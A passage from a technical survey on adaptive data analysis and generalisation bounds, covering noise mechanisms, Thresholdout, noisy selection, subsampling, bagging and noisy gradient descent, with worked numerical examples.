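average overfitting ≤ √k/(2nσ).

The total error of an answer is therefore about σ + √k/(2nσ). The product of the two terms doesn't depend on σ, so their sum is smallest when they are equal. This gives

σ = √( √k/(2n) )  and a total error of 2σ = √( 2√k/n ).

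Setting the total equal to α and solving for the sample size gives n = 2√k/α².

For n = 10,000 and k = 1,000, the best σ is about 0.04 and the total error is about 0.08. With added noise, answering 1,000 queries with an error of 0.1 requires about 6,300 messages. Using a fresh batch of 25 messages for each query would give the same typical error but require 25,000 messages. For a million queries, adding noise requires 200,000 messages, compared with 25 million for fresh batches. Below 64 queries, fresh batches require fewer messages than adding noise.

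These figures describe a typical answer. The largest of 1,000 normal draws is about 3.4σ in size, so with σ = 0.04 the worst of the 1,000 answers may be off by as much as 0.18 on average. Reducing σ to 0.021 lowers this bound to 0.15. Bounding the worst answer's error multiplies the required sample size by a factor of order √log k.

All of these are averages over the draw of the data and the noise. Guarantees that rarely fail are much harder to prove. For example, at n = 10,000, the transfer theorem covered only two answers.

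Bassily and colleagues point out that no differentially private mechanism can do substantially better in general, so a large improvement would need a weaker form of stability or a different approach. *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams* (2026) calls it a central question whether √k/α + 1/α² examples are enough. For k = 1,000 and α = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms, that would be about 420 examples instead of 3,200.

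### The majority-vote attack against noisy scores

With exact scores, the majority-vote attack with 1,000 random classifiers reaches a holdout accuracy of 60% on 10,000 coin-flip labels.

Now suppose the competition adds Gaussian noise with σ = 0.04 to every score. The accuracy of a random classifier varies by only about 0.005 around one half, so the noise is eight times larger than the luck that the contestant wants to detect. A reported score falls on the correct side of one half only 54% of the time. Once the contestant has reversed the classifiers with reported scores below one half, their average advantage is

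√(2/π) · 0.005² / √(0.005² + σ²),

which is 0.05 percentage points, down from 0.4 without noise. The vote combines 1,000 of these advantages as before, and its holdout accuracy is Φ(0.031), or about 51.3%. The false gain has fallen from 10 points to 1.3.

| Queries (k) | Best σ | Bound on average overfitting | False gain with exact scores | False gain with noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.022 | 2.2 points | 3.2 points | 0.7 points |
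| 1,000 | 0.040 | 4.0 points | 10.0 points | 1.3 points |
| 10,000 | 0.071 | 7.1 points | 28.8 points | 2.2 points |

If the contestant weights each vote by how far its reported score is from one half, the gain for k = 1,000 rises to 1.6 points. When the noise is much larger than the sampling error, this attack gains about 0.4 times the bound √k/(2nσ), so a better proof could lower the bound by at most a factor of about 2.5.

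The contestant can still overcome a fixed amount of noise by submitting more classifiers. With σ = 0.04, about 64,000 random classifiers would restore the gain of 10 points. The mechanism therefore has to limit the number of queries or use a σ chosen for the number it will answer.

### Thresholdout, a reusable holdout

The Gaussian mechanism treats every query as equally risky. An analyst usually has a training set as well, and many scores on it are accurate. Thresholdout, which Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2015, uses the holdout set mainly to check the training scores. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) presents this as an alternative to preregistration, which requires researchers to fix the whole analysis in advance.

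The analyst has full access to the training set but can access the holdout set only through the algorithm. The algorithm takes a threshold T, a tolerance u that determines the noise, and a budget B. All noise comes from Laplace distributions, and the noise sizes below are average absolute values.

1. Add noise of size 4u to T. This noisy threshold stays in place until step 4 replaces it.
2. For each query, compute the mean on the training set and on the holdout set. Compare the difference between them with the noisy threshold plus fresh noise of size 8u.
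3. If the difference is below that level, return the training mean.
4. Otherwise, return the holdout mean plus noise of size 2u, reduce the budget by one and draw a new noisy threshold.
5. Stop answering when the budget reaches zero.

Step 3 adds nothing to the privacy loss, however often it occurs. Suppose the algorithm returns a long run of training means and then one holdout mean. Replacing one holdout example changes every difference by at most 1/n. If the noise on the threshold were larger by 1/n, every difference that was below the noisy threshold would stay below it. If the noise in the last comparison were also smaller by 2/n, the last difference would still exceed the noisy threshold. These two shifts change the probability of the noise by factors of at most e^(1/(4nu)) and e^(2/(8nu)), whose product, e^(1/(2nu)), does not depend on the length of the run. Releasing the noisy holdout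 mean contributes another factor of e^(1/(2nu)), so each unit of budget used adds 1/(nu) to the differential privacy parameter.

The holdout set therefore needs to grow only logarithmically with the total number of queries. The number of queries can be exponential in n, as long as the number that overfit the training set grows more slowly than n².

The constants are less encouraging. With a budget of B = u²n, Dwork and colleagues prove that any given answer is within T + (t + 1)u of the population mean, except with probability at most 6·exp(−u²n) + exp(−t/8). Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence, using T = 0.02 and u = 0.003, requires about 720,000 holdout examples and allows only six answers from the holdout set. The guarantee on average overfitting is much better. With n = 10,000 and u = 0.01, each unit of budget has a privacy loss of 0.01, so after 100 releases the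 average overfitting to the holdout set is at most 0.01 × √100 / 2 = 0.05.

#### The synthetic experiment

Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on data with nothing to find. The training and holdout sets each had 10,000 examples with 10,000 attributes drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the labels were fair coin flips. The simulated analyst built a classifier in three steps:

1. Measure how strongly each attribute correlates with the label on both sets.
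2. Keep the attributes whose two correlations have the same sign and are both at least 1/√n = 0.01 in size. From these, choose up to 500 with the largest training correlations.
3. Let the chosen attributes vote, each with the sign of its correlation.

With 500 attributes and an ordinary holdout set, the classifier's average accuracy over 100 runs was above 63% on both the training and holdout sets. On fresh data it stayed at 50%. The holdout set did not reveal the overfitting because the analyst had already used it to choose the attributes.

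A short calculation reproduces the 63%. About 500 attributes (5%) pass the filter by chance. Their average holdout correlation is about 0.015, so the sum of their votes has a mean of 7.6 in favour of the correct label and a standard deviation of 22.4. The classifier is then right with probability Φ(0.34), or 63%.

In the run with Thresholdout, the threshold was 0.04 and the tolerance 0.01. An attribute's training and holdout correlations typically differ by only 0.014, so the algorithm usually returns the training correlation, and the choice of attributes reveals little about the holdout set. The final classifier still overfits the training set, but its holdout accuracy is now close to 50%, and Thresholdout reports this. When a classifier's training and holdout accuracies differ by less than about 0.04, the algorithm returns the training accuracy, which can be too high by up to about 0.04.

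In a second experiment, 20 of the attributes had a weak real connection to the label, with their means shifted by 0.06 in its direction. A vote among only those 20 would be right about 61% of the time. The analyst still found a good classifier when using Thresholdout, so the protection did not hide the real pattern.

Dwork and colleagues used Gaussian noise and a smaller tolerance than the proof requires, so their experiment does not test the theorem directly. With n = 10,000 and u = 0.01, the theorem's bound on the failure probability is above 1.

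Thresholdout also saves budget only if most training scores are nearly right. Suppose a neural network has a training error of 0 and a true error of 10%. With a threshold of 0.04 and little noise, almost every request for its score uses budget. *Guilt Free Data Reuse* gives a later version of the theorem that allows any other dataset to replace the training set, so an analyst could use a separate validation set, on which the scores of new networks are more likely to be close to the truth.

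### Choosing a hypothesis with noise

Sometimes the analyst needs to know only which hypothesis is best. Suppose filter A labels 9,500 of 10,000 holdout messages correctly and filter B 9,499. The ordinary argmax, which returns the hypothesis with the highest score, picks A. If we replace a message that only A labels correctly with one that only B does, the counts become 9,499 and 9,500, and the argmax picks B. Replacing one example has changed the probability of choosing A from 1 to 0, even though the filters are almost equally good.

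The exponential mechanism makes the choice at random. If c(h) is the number of messages that h labels correctly, it picks h with probability proportional to

exp( ε·c(h)/2 ).

Replacing one message changes each c(h) by at most 1, so it changes this weight and the sum of all the weights each by a factor of at most e^(ε/2). The choice is therefore ε-differentially private. With ε = 0.1, the mechanism picks A with probability 51.2% before the replacement and 48.8% after it. If A were ahead by 100 messages, the mechanism would pick it 99.3% of the time.

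This randomness reduces accuracy only slightly. Bassily and colleagues prove an inequality which implies that, with D candidates, the chosen one's average score is at most 2·ln D/(εn) below the best. For D = 1,000, ε = 0.1 and n = 10,000, this bound is 1.4 percentage points.

#### Report-noisy-max and permute-and-flip

Report-noisy-max reaches the same goal by adding independent noise to every score and returning only the winner's name. *The Permute-and-Flip Mechanism is Identical to Report-Noisy-Max with Exponential Noise* (Ding, Kifer and colleagues, 2021) lists three versions, which use Gumbel, Laplace and exponential noise. With Gumbel noise, which is skewed towards large positive values, report-noisy-max is identical to the exponential mechanism. For ε = 0.1, the Gumbel noise has a scale of 20 messages, or 0.2 percentage points when n = 10,000. The scale doesn't grow with the number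 of candidates because the mechanism releases none of the scores.

The version with exponential noise is equivalent to the permute-and-flip procedure of McKenna and Sheldon (2020), which goes through the candidates in random order and returns the first one it accepts. It accepts a candidate with probability exp(−ε·d/2), where d is the number of messages by which the candidate trails the best. The expected score of the candidate it returns is never lower than with the exponential mechanism. When A is ahead by 100 messages, permute-and-flip picks B with probability 0.34%, about half as often as the exponential mechanism does.

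These mechanisms scale the noise to the largest change that one example could make to a score on any dataset. Some scores, such as medians, can change a lot on a few unusual datasets but hardly at all on most. *Differentially Private Selection using Smooth Sensitivity* (2024) adapts the noise to the data in such cases. This doesn't help when the score is accuracy, because one example can change accuracy by about 1/n on almost any dataset.

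#### When noisy selection is worth it

If the analyst chooses only once, from a list fixed in advance, the union bound already limits the overfitting of the highest-scoring hypothesis without added noise. Noise becomes useful when the analyst chooses many times and each list depends on the earlier choices, as when building a model one feature at a time.

With k rounds of D candidates each, the shortfall in score is at most 2·ln D/(εn) and the average overfitting is at most ε√k/2. Choosing ε to balance these two bounds gives a total of 2·√(√k·ln D/n), so the required sample size again grows with √k.

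Without noise, the winners can form at most D^k different sequences, so the information bound from the previous section limits the average overfitting to √(k·ln D/(2n)). For D = 1,000 and n = 10,000, this bound is smaller than the bound with noise for ten rounds (0.06 against 0.09) but larger for 1,000 rounds (0.59 against 0.30). The two bounds are equal at 64 rounds for any D and n.

### Randomness from subsampling

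A mechanism can also get its noise from random sampling. In *Subsampling Suffices for Adaptive Data Analysis*, Blanc (2023) answers a query q by drawing m examples at random from the dataset. Each example x is assigned the value 1 with probability q(x) and 0 otherwise, and the answer is the average of these values. With m = 156, the answer's standard deviation is at most 0.04, the same as that of the Gaussian noise in the earlier example.

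Blanc proves that if an analyst asks k adaptive queries, each computed on a random subsample of w examples and with r possible outputs, the mutual information between the responses and the dataset is at most 4kw(r − 1)/n. Each vote is one such query, with w = 1 and r = 2. For 1,000 answers with 156 votes each, the mutual information is at most 62 nats, which limits the average overfitting to √(62/20,000) ≈ 0.056. The corresponding bound for Gaussian noise is 0.040. In general, the two bounds differ only by a factor of √2.

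Subsampled answers are not usefully differentially private. If only one of 10,000 messages contains the word "lottery", a vote of 1 on whether a message contains it reveals that this message is in the dataset. Differential privacy allows this only if δ_p is at least 1/10,000 for each vote, and over 156,000 votes these values add up to more than 15. Blanc's proof instead uses a form of KL stability that averages over which examples are left out, so a rare revealing vote does little harm.

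The sampling noise also adapts to the query. If a filter has an error rate of 1%, the standard deviation of the average vote is only 0.008. *Calibrating Noise to Variance in Adaptive Data Analysis* achieves a similar effect by adding Gaussian noise whose variance is proportional to the query's empirical variance, with a minimum value. According to Blanc, the sample size that method needs grows like 1/δ, where δ is the failure probability, while the voting mechanism's grows only logarithmically in 1/δ. Blanc also describes a mechanism by Dagan and Kur whose noise never exceeds a fixed limit. Its dependence on k and δ is slightly better than the voting mechanism's, but it doesn't benefit from low-variance queries.

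Voting also requires reading only 156 of the 10,000 messages for each answer, and an analyst can stop early once the votes settle the question. The same theorem covers outputs for which a suitable noise distribution would be hard to design, such as the name of a category. Suppose every query runs an arbitrary test on 100 random messages and returns yes or no. For 1,000 adaptive queries, about 100 × √2,000 ≈ 4,500 messages are enough, up to a constant factor, compared with 100,000 if each query uses fresh data.

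Blanc notes that stochastic gradient descent already subsamples its data. But the bound grows with the number of possible outputs, and a gradient at full precision has far too many. The bound is therefore useful only if each step outputs a few bits, such as the sign of one coordinate of the gradient.

### Averaging over subsamples

Bagging trains the same algorithm on many random subsamples and averages the predictions. Practitioners have long used it to steady unstable methods such as decision trees. *Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability* (Soloff, Barber and Willett, 2023) proves that bagging stabilises any algorithm whose predictions lie in a bounded range, whatever the data. The paper defines an algorithm as stable if, for every dataset and test point, only a small fraction of the training examples would change the prediction by more than a set amount if removed individually.

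A simple case shows why no assumptions are needed. Suppose each subsample, or bag, contains half of the n examples, predictions lie in [0,1], and we average over all possible bags. Removing example i leaves only the bags without i, so the prediction changes a lot only if the bags' outputs correlate strongly with whether they contain i. But the outputs have a variance of at most 1/4, and they can't correlate strongly with the presence of many examples at once. The mean square change over all i is at most 1/(4(n − 1)). For n = 10,000, the root mean square change is therefore at most about 0.005, and removing an example can move a prediction by more than 0.05 for at most 1% of the examples.

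This kind of stability does not prevent memorisation, because a prediction can depend heavily on one example while the average over i stays small. After bagging with half-size bags, the papaya memoriser predicts 0.5 for a tasty training papaya, because half of the bags contain it, and 0 for a new tasty papaya. If the loss is the distance between prediction and label, the generalisation gap falls only from 0.5 to 0.25. Smaller bags reduce it further. With bags of 100 out of 10,000 papayas, the averaged learner is uniformly stable with γ = 0.01, like the earlier learner that trains on 100 randomly drawn examples.

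Averaging also leaves discrete choices unstable. If the bagged probability of spam is 0.501, a change of 0.005 can reverse the label. In *Building a stable classifier with the inflated argmax* (2024), Soloff, Barber and Willett therefore follow bagging with the inflated argmax, which returns every label that is close enough to having the highest score. It gives both labels when they are nearly tied and only one when the gap is clear. Combining it with bagging makes the selected labels of any classifier provably stable. *Stabilizing black-box model selection with the inflated argmax* (2024) applies the same idea to choosing between models.

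When answers nearly tie, the inflated argmax may return several of them, which is useful if a person will make the final decision. The exponential mechanism always returns a single answer, and its differential privacy also protects later choices that depend on that answer.

### Correlated data and overlapping queries

The results for noisy answers assume independent examples. Real datasets often violate this, for instance when many messages come from the same sender. Some queries then can't be answered accurately from the data, even if they weren't chosen adaptively. A common remedy is to allow only concentrated queries, whose empirical mean on a fresh dataset is very likely to fall within a small margin t of the population mean.

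Rapoport, Cohen and Stemmer (2025), in *Tight Bounds for Answering Adaptively Chosen Concentrated Queries*, show that restricting queries to concentrated ones is not enough to recover the usual guarantees. Up to logarithmic factors, a mechanism that adds independent noise to empirical means can answer only about 1/t² adaptive concentrated queries. If t is of order 1/√n, as for independent data, this is about n queries, compared with about n² when the data are independent.

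Their attack uses a dataset of repeated messages. For n = 10,000 and t = 0.01, the dataset contains 100 different messages, each repeated 100 times and drawn from its own group of possible messages. Every query in the main phase assigns random values of 0 or 1 within one group and 0 everywhere else. Its mean is always between 0 and 0.01, so the query is concentrated. But the analyst gradually learns from the answers which message from the group is in the dataset. Once the analyst has identified all 100, the final query of the two-query attack makes the mechanism fail.

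Rapoport and colleagues also prove a nearly matching guarantee. They compare the real mechanism with an imaginary one that adds the same noise to the true population means. As long as every empirical mean is within t of its population mean, each answer gives little evidence of which mechanism produced it, and the differences stay small for up to about 1/t² answers. The imaginary mechanism is accurate by construction, so the real one is too. The negative result applies only to mechanisms that add noise independently of the query, so other methods may do better.

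Adding independent noise to each answer can also add more noise than necessary when queries overlap. If an analyst asks the same question 1,000 times, the mechanism could add noise once and repeat the answer, instead of using enough noise to protect 1,000 separate answers. Factorisation mechanisms generalise this idea by answering a chosen set of basic queries with noise, then combining the results to answer the analyst's queries. Finding the best basic queries normally requires knowing all the analyst's queries in advance.

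Nikolov, Tang and Ullman found a way to choose the basic queries as the analyst's queries arrive, but its answers could be inaccurate if the analyst adapted. An analyst can use past answers to learn about the noise and construct a query in which the errors add up instead of cancelling. Nikolov and Tang's *Private Online Release of Adaptive Linear Queries* solved this problem in November 2026. Their mechanism keeps a public estimate of the answers to the basic queries and privately tests whether it is accurate enough for each new query. It releases a new noisy answer and corrects the estimate only when the test fails. As in Thresholdout, queries that pass the test use almost none of the privacy budget.

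The mechanism's error is at most a power of log N times that of the best factorisation for queries known in advance, where N is the number of possible examples. For large datasets, the best factorisation is close to the best that any differentially private mechanism can do, so adaptivity increases the error by at most such a factor. Nikolov and Tang also prove that a loss of at least order √log N / log log N is unavoidable when queries arrive one at a time, even if the analyst does not adapt.

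The result is mainly theoretical so far. One component alone multiplies the upper bound by (log N)³, or about 2,600 when N is one million. The benefit also depends on how much the queries overlap. The random classifiers in the majority-vote attack have almost nothing in common, so even the best factorisation needs noise that grows like √k to answer them.

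## Adding noise to each training update

Gradient descent is itself an adaptive analysis, because each step computes the average gradient over the training set at parameters that depend on earlier gradients. Each coordinate of that gradient is an average over the examples, so apart from its scale it is a statistical query. Training a model with a million parameters for 10,000 steps involves ten billion such queries. Noisy gradient descent applies the Gaussian mechanism to all of them by adding fresh normal noise at every update.

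### The noisy update

Let clip(g) be the gradient g, shortened to length L if it is longer than that. The version that uses all n examples at every step is

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η · (1/n) · Σᵢ clip(∇ℓ(wₜ, zᵢ)) + σξₜ,

where ξₜ is a vector of independent standard normal draws. Because the algorithm clips each example's gradient before averaging, replacing one example moves the average by at most 2L/n. If it clipped only the average, one extreme example could move the result by up to 2L. The limit applies to the length of the whole vector, so σ doesn't have to grow with the number of coordinates, even though each coordinate is a separate query.

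Two well-known versions of the algorithm choose σ differently. **Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics** (SGLD) ties σ to the step size η. *Non-Convex Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (Raginsky, Rakhlin and Telgarsky, 2017) uses σ = √(2η/β), where β is called the inverse temperature and a high β means little noise. The name comes from Langevin's equation in physics, which describes a particle that drifts downhill while being hit by random collisions. With very small steps and enough time, the distribution of the parameters approaches the Gibbs distribution, whose density is proportional to exp(−β·R_S(w)). For losses in [0,1], this is the exponential mechanism applied to parameter vectors, with β = εn/2.

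**Differentially private SGD** (DP-SGD) sets its noise level to meet a privacy budget (ε, δ_p) for the whole run. It clips the gradient of each example in a random batch of size b, averages the clipped gradients, and adds noise in proportion to L/b before multiplying by the step size η. The noise in each update, σ, is therefore proportional to η, so halving η halves σ, whereas in SGLD it reduces σ by only about 30%. Many papers on SGLD also assume that gradients are bounded instead of clipping them. In *Privacy of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Altschuler and Talwar (2022) treat SGLD and DP-SGD as essentially one algorithm and note that privacy libraries for TensorFlow, PyTorch and JAX include it.

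### From one update to the whole run

Suppose we run the full-batch algorithm on two neighbouring datasets from the same starting point. The following argument bounds its uniform stability.

1. If both runs are at the same point wₜ, their next positions have normal distributions with the same σ and with means at most 2ηL/n apart. The KL divergence between them is the squared distance between the means divided by 2σ², so it is at most 2η²L²/(n²σ²).
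2. By the chain rule, the KL divergence between two sequences of parameters is the sum over steps of the average divergence at each step, given the same past. Line 1 applies to every term, so T updates give at most 2Tη²L²/(n²σ²).
3. The final parameters are post-processing of the whole sequence, so their divergence is no larger.
4. Pinsker's inequality states that the probability of any set of outputs differs by at most the square root of half the KL divergence, which here is ηL√T/(nσ).
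5. For a test loss in [0,1], the expected loss at any point differs by at most the same amount. Therefore γ ≤ ηL√T/(nσ).

With L = 1, η = 0.1, T = 10,000, n = 50,000 and σ = 0.01, one update adds at most 8 × 10⁻⁸ to the divergence, and all 10,000 updates together add at most 0.0008. So γ is at most √(0.0008/2) = 0.02.

This is close to the best possible value. Suppose the training loss is −zw for a single parameter w, with z = 1 for tasty papayas and z = −1 for the others. Replacing a tasty papaya with one that isn't tasty lowers the final w by 0.04 on average. The accumulated noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 × √10,000 = 1. If two normal distributions have this standard deviation and their means are 0.04 apart, the probability of any set of outputs differs between them by at most 0.016.

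The argument does not require convexity or smoothness, because line 2 compares the two runs only from the same point, so there is no need to track how far apart they drift. It therefore covers two cases where the earlier bounds failed: full-batch gradient descent on non-convex losses, and the 0-1 loss.

Mou, Wang and colleagues (2017) explain in *Generalization Bounds of SGLD for Non-convex Learning* that noise lets a run close to a ridge between two valleys of the loss fall to either side at random. Suppose two runs differ in one training example, which puts their next positions 0.000004 apart, on opposite sides of the ridge. Without noise, they always land on different sides. With noise of standard deviation σ = 0.01, each run lands on a given side with probability about one half, and the two runs' probabilities differ by only 0.00016.

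A similar calculation gives a differential privacy guarantee. It uses the Rényi divergence of order α, which equals the KL divergence at α = 1 and gives more weight to rare, revealing outputs as α grows. Using rules that Altschuler and Talwar quote for adding up these divergences and converting them, the run in the example is (ε, δ_p)-differentially private with

ε = 0.0008α + ln(1/δ_p)/(α − 1)

for any α > 1. With δ_p = 10⁻⁵, the best choice is α ≈ 121, which gives ε ≈ 0.19. A budget of ε = 2 would allow a tenth of the noise, σ = 0.001, but the bound on γ would then rise to 0.2.

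Training on random batches loses about as much privacy as training on full batches. A batch of size b includes the changed example with probability b/n, but the example can then move the average gradient by 2L/b instead of 2L/n. An observer doesn't know whether the batch included the changed example, so the two effects cancel up to a constant factor if there is enough noise. In the worked example, batches of 114 or more satisfy Altschuler and Talwar's condition.

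### The length of the noise

The bound on γ does not depend on the number of parameters d, but the noise vector has a length of about σ√d. With σ = 0.01 and a million parameters, this is about 10. The gradient step has a length of at most ηL = 0.1, so the noise is at least 100 times as long. The smaller noise that a budget of ε = 2 allows is still at least ten times as long as the gradient step.

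Training can still make progress because the noise is spread over all directions. Along the gradient, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, a tenth of a full-length step. If the gradient kept the same direction for 10,000 full-length steps, they would add up to a distance of 1,000, while the noise in that direction would grow only to about 1.

The noise in the other 999,999 directions is more of a problem. If the loss has curvature 1 in every direction, the noise in a single update raises the loss by σ²d/2 = 50 on average. If the loss has that curvature in only 100 directions and is flat in the rest, the increase is 0.005. A large model can therefore tolerate this much noise only if its loss is almost flat in most directions. For convex losses, Pensia, Jog and Loh (2018) prove a bound on the optimisation error in *Generalization Error Bounds for Noisy, Iterative Algorithms* that includes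 a noise term of dσ²/(2η). In the example, this term is 0.05 for 100 parameters and 500 for a million.

### How the bounds grow with training time

For SGLD, substituting σ² = 2η/β into the stability bound gives γ ≤ (L/n)·√(βηT/2). The bound depends on the number of steps T only through the total step size ηT, and grows with the square root of ηT. Mou and colleagues prove a bound of the same order for updates that use one random example at a time. Their proof requires ηβL² to be below 1, because the noise must hide a whole gradient instead of a change of 2L/n in an average. The example corresponds to β = 2,000, so if L = 1, their proof requires a step size below 0.0005.

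Mou and colleagues also have a bound that gives less weight to early steps. If training includes weight decay, a penalty of (λ/2)·‖w‖² that pulls the parameters towards zero, a step's contribution shrinks exponentially with the sum of the step sizes after it. This bound also uses the actual lengths of the gradients, which usually fall during training, instead of the worst case L. But it shrinks only as 1/√n rather than 1/n.

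Pensia and colleagues apply the chain rule to the mutual information between the parameters and the whole training set. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) credits them with first recognising how well this rule suits iterative algorithms. For losses in [0,1], their result is

|E[gap]| ≤ √( (1/(4n)) · Σₜ η²L²/σ² ).

In the example this equals 2.2, compared with 0.02 from the stability argument. It is larger because the noise in their proof has to hide the whole gradient, of length up to L, rather than only the effect of replacing one example. But the bound is more general. It covers any function of all the intermediate parameters, such as their average, and allows some examples to be sampled more often than others. It also extends to unbounded losses with well-behaved tails and, with twice the mutual information, to a noisy form of momentum.

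Later papers replaced the worst-case L with measurements taken during training. *Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods* (Haghifam, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues, 2022) reports that such bounds are non-vacuous for SGLD on modern networks and datasets.

Raginsky and colleagues instead compare SGLD with its equilibrium, the Gibbs distribution. They assume smooth losses that are also dissipative, which means that far from the origin the gradient always pushes the parameters back. Their proof adds up three errors:

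- The difference between the actual updates and a process with infinitely small steps grows in proportion to ηT. For exact gradients, it is of order η^(1/4)·ηT.
- The distance of that continuous process from equilibrium shrinks exponentially with ηT.
- The Gibbs distribution has its own generalisation gap, of order (β + d)²/(λ*n), where λ* measures how quickly the continuous process forgets its starting point.

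Training must therefore run long enough to reach equilibrium, with steps small enough to limit the first error. Reaching an error of a takes on the order of 1/a⁴ steps, so halving the error takes 16 times as many. On non-convex losses, λ* can be exponentially small in the number of parameters, because a run may take extremely long to cross from one valley to another.

### Bounds that stop growing

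If the gap grew without limit, long training would eventually lose its guarantee at any noise level. Contraction can prevent this by bringing runs that have drifted apart back together. Keeping the intermediate parameters secret can also prevent it, because later noise can then hide information from earlier updates.

Farghly and Rebeschini (2021), in *Time-independent Generalization Bounds for SGLD in Non-convex Settings*, use contraction to bound the distance between two training runs whose data differ in one example. When a batch leaves out that example, both runs follow the same update rule and their distributions move closer together. A batch that includes it can push the distributions apart by at most about 2ηL. Over time the two effects balance, and the distance stops growing.

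On a non-convex loss, two training runs in different valleys would normally stay apart. Weight decay keeps them from getting too far from each other, and the noise brings them together. In the proof, the second run gets the same noise as the first, except that the component along the line between them is reversed, so the distance between the runs fluctuates until they meet. This reversal doesn't change the distribution of either run on its own.

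For batches of k examples in continuous time, the bound is proportional to

(k/n) · min{ ηT, (C + 1)·n/(n − k) }.

If k = n, every update uses the changed example and this bound never levels off. The constant C is also a serious limitation. If the weight decay λ is smaller than the smoothness s, C contains the factor exp(2βL²(s − λ)/λ²). With β = 2,000, L = s = 1 and λ = 0.01, the exponent is about 40 million, so the bound levels off far too late to matter. With λ = 1, which is strong enough to make the training objective convex, C falls to 32,000. Discrete steps add an error of order √(ηd). To keep that error at 1/n, the step size η must be of order 1/(n²d), or 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ for 50,000 examples and a million parameters.

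Altschuler and Talwar's result has much better constants, but it requires convex, smooth losses, and the algorithm must project the parameters onto a region of limited diameter D after every update. As an example, we can set D = 1, use full batches and keep the other numbers from before.

1. Look back to 250,000 steps before the end. However long the two runs have already lasted, they are at most 1 apart.
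2. On a convex, smooth loss, a gradient step never increases this distance, except by the 0.000004 that the changed example can add. Over 250,000 steps, these additions come to at most 1.
3. The noise therefore has to hide a total distance of 2. Hiding it in a single step would give a KL divergence of 20,000. Spreading it evenly over 250,000 steps gives only 0.08.

By Pinsker's inequality, γ is at most 0.2 for any number of steps, whereas the chain-rule bound passes 0.2 after a million steps and keeps growing. For random batches, Altschuler and Talwar prove that the privacy loss stops increasing after a number of steps of order nD/(ηL), which is 500,000 here. They also prove a matching lower bound. If the loss is strongly convex with parameter λ, the number of steps is only of order 1/(ηλ), up to logarithmic factors, which is 500 for λ = 0.02.

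This guarantee covers only the final parameters. Suppose the papaya learner with loss −zw runs for 100 million steps in an interval of length 1. Anyone who sees every intermediate value of w can average the changes and tell which of two neighbouring datasets produced them about 98% of the time. Someone who sees only the last value is right at most 60% of the time, if both datasets are equally likely. A company that publishes regular checkpoints, or a researcher who looks through all of them to pick the best, can therefore rely only on the bound that grows with √T.

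The noise must also be small compared with the region. With a million parameters and σ = 0.01, each update adds a noise vector of length about 10, which is too large for a region of diameter 1. Non-convex losses are even harder to handle, because gradient steps push training runs apart at the border between two valleys of the loss.

*Temperature is All You Need for Generalization in Langevin Dynamics* (Harel, Wolanowsky and colleagues, 2025) avoids the need for contraction. It analyses Langevin dynamics in continuous time, with either a weak weight decay matched to the random starting distribution or a uniformly random start in a bounded box. In both cases, the equilibrium density is the starting density multiplied by exp(−β·R_S(w)) and rescaled.

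Their proof uses a general form of the second law of thermodynamics, which states that the KL divergence of such a process from its equilibrium never increases. Comparing the starting, current and equilibrium distributions then shows that the current distribution's KL divergence from the start is at most β times the fall in the average training loss. That fall can't exceed the initial loss. With probability at least 1 − δ over the data, the average gap at any time is therefore at most

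√( (β·E[R_S(w₁)] + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

If the training loss can't be negative, this bound doesn't depend on training time, the number of parameters or the shape of the loss. A logistic classifier that starts with equal probabilities for both classes has an initial loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69. With that loss, β = 2,000, n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.12. The test loss must lie in [0,1] but can differ from the training loss.

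The main restriction is that the steps are infinitely small. The general theorem also covers discrete algorithms, but only if their equilibrium has a suitable form, which is hard to establish for ordinary SGLD. *Generalization Bounds for Markov Algorithms through Entropy Flow Computations* (2025) instead lets a discrete algorithm's updates happen at random times, so that tools for continuous processes apply. For SGLD, this approach gives bounds of the same order as those of Mou and colleagues.

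The table compares how the bounds depend on training time. It leaves out constants, which may depend on β, L, d and the weight decay. The row for Altschuler and Talwar assumes a test loss in [0,1].

| Source | Main assumptions | Order of the bound on the gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raginsky and colleagues | Smooth, dissipative, exact gradients | η^(1/4)·ηT + e^(−ηT/c) + 1/n |
| Mou and colleagues | Bounded loss and gradients | √(ηT)/n |
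| Pensia and colleagues | Bounded gradients | √(ηT/n) |
| Farghly and Rebeschini | Bounded gradients, smooth, weight decay, batches smaller than n | min{ηT, 1}·(1/n + √η) |
| Altschuler and Talwar | Convex, smooth, bounded region | (η/(nσ))·√min{T, nD/(ηL)} |
| Harel and colleagues | Continuous time, matched starting distribution | √(β·initial loss/n) |

### Noise that exists only in the proof

Most networks come from ordinary SGD or Adam, a popular variant that adjusts the step size for each parameter, without added noise. *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (2026) reports that no usable bound on the information terms is known for these methods on deep networks. Neu, Dziugaite and colleagues (2021), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, found a way to bound ordinary SGD by adding noise only in the analysis. They imagine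 a second path that follows the real one:

real path: wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − ηGₜ

virtual path: w̃ₜ₊₁ = w̃ₜ − ηGₜ + σξₜ

Both paths use the gradient Gₜ from the real parameters wₜ. The virtual path is therefore always the real one plus accumulated noise, and the noise never affects training. The chain rule bounds the information in w̃, and a second term covers the difference in loss between w̃ and w at the end. For losses in [0,1],

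|E[gap]| ≤ √( (1/n) · Σₜ (η²/σ²)·E[Vₜ + Γₜ] ) + P.

Here Vₜ is the average squared distance between the batch gradient and the population gradient at wₜ. Γₜ measures how much the accumulated noise would change the population gradient, and P compares how much it would change the final training loss and the final test loss. More noise reduces the effect of Vₜ but increases P. The bound holds for every fixed σ, so one can choose the best σ without retraining. The bound is smaller for runs with consistent gradients that end in a flat region of the loss.

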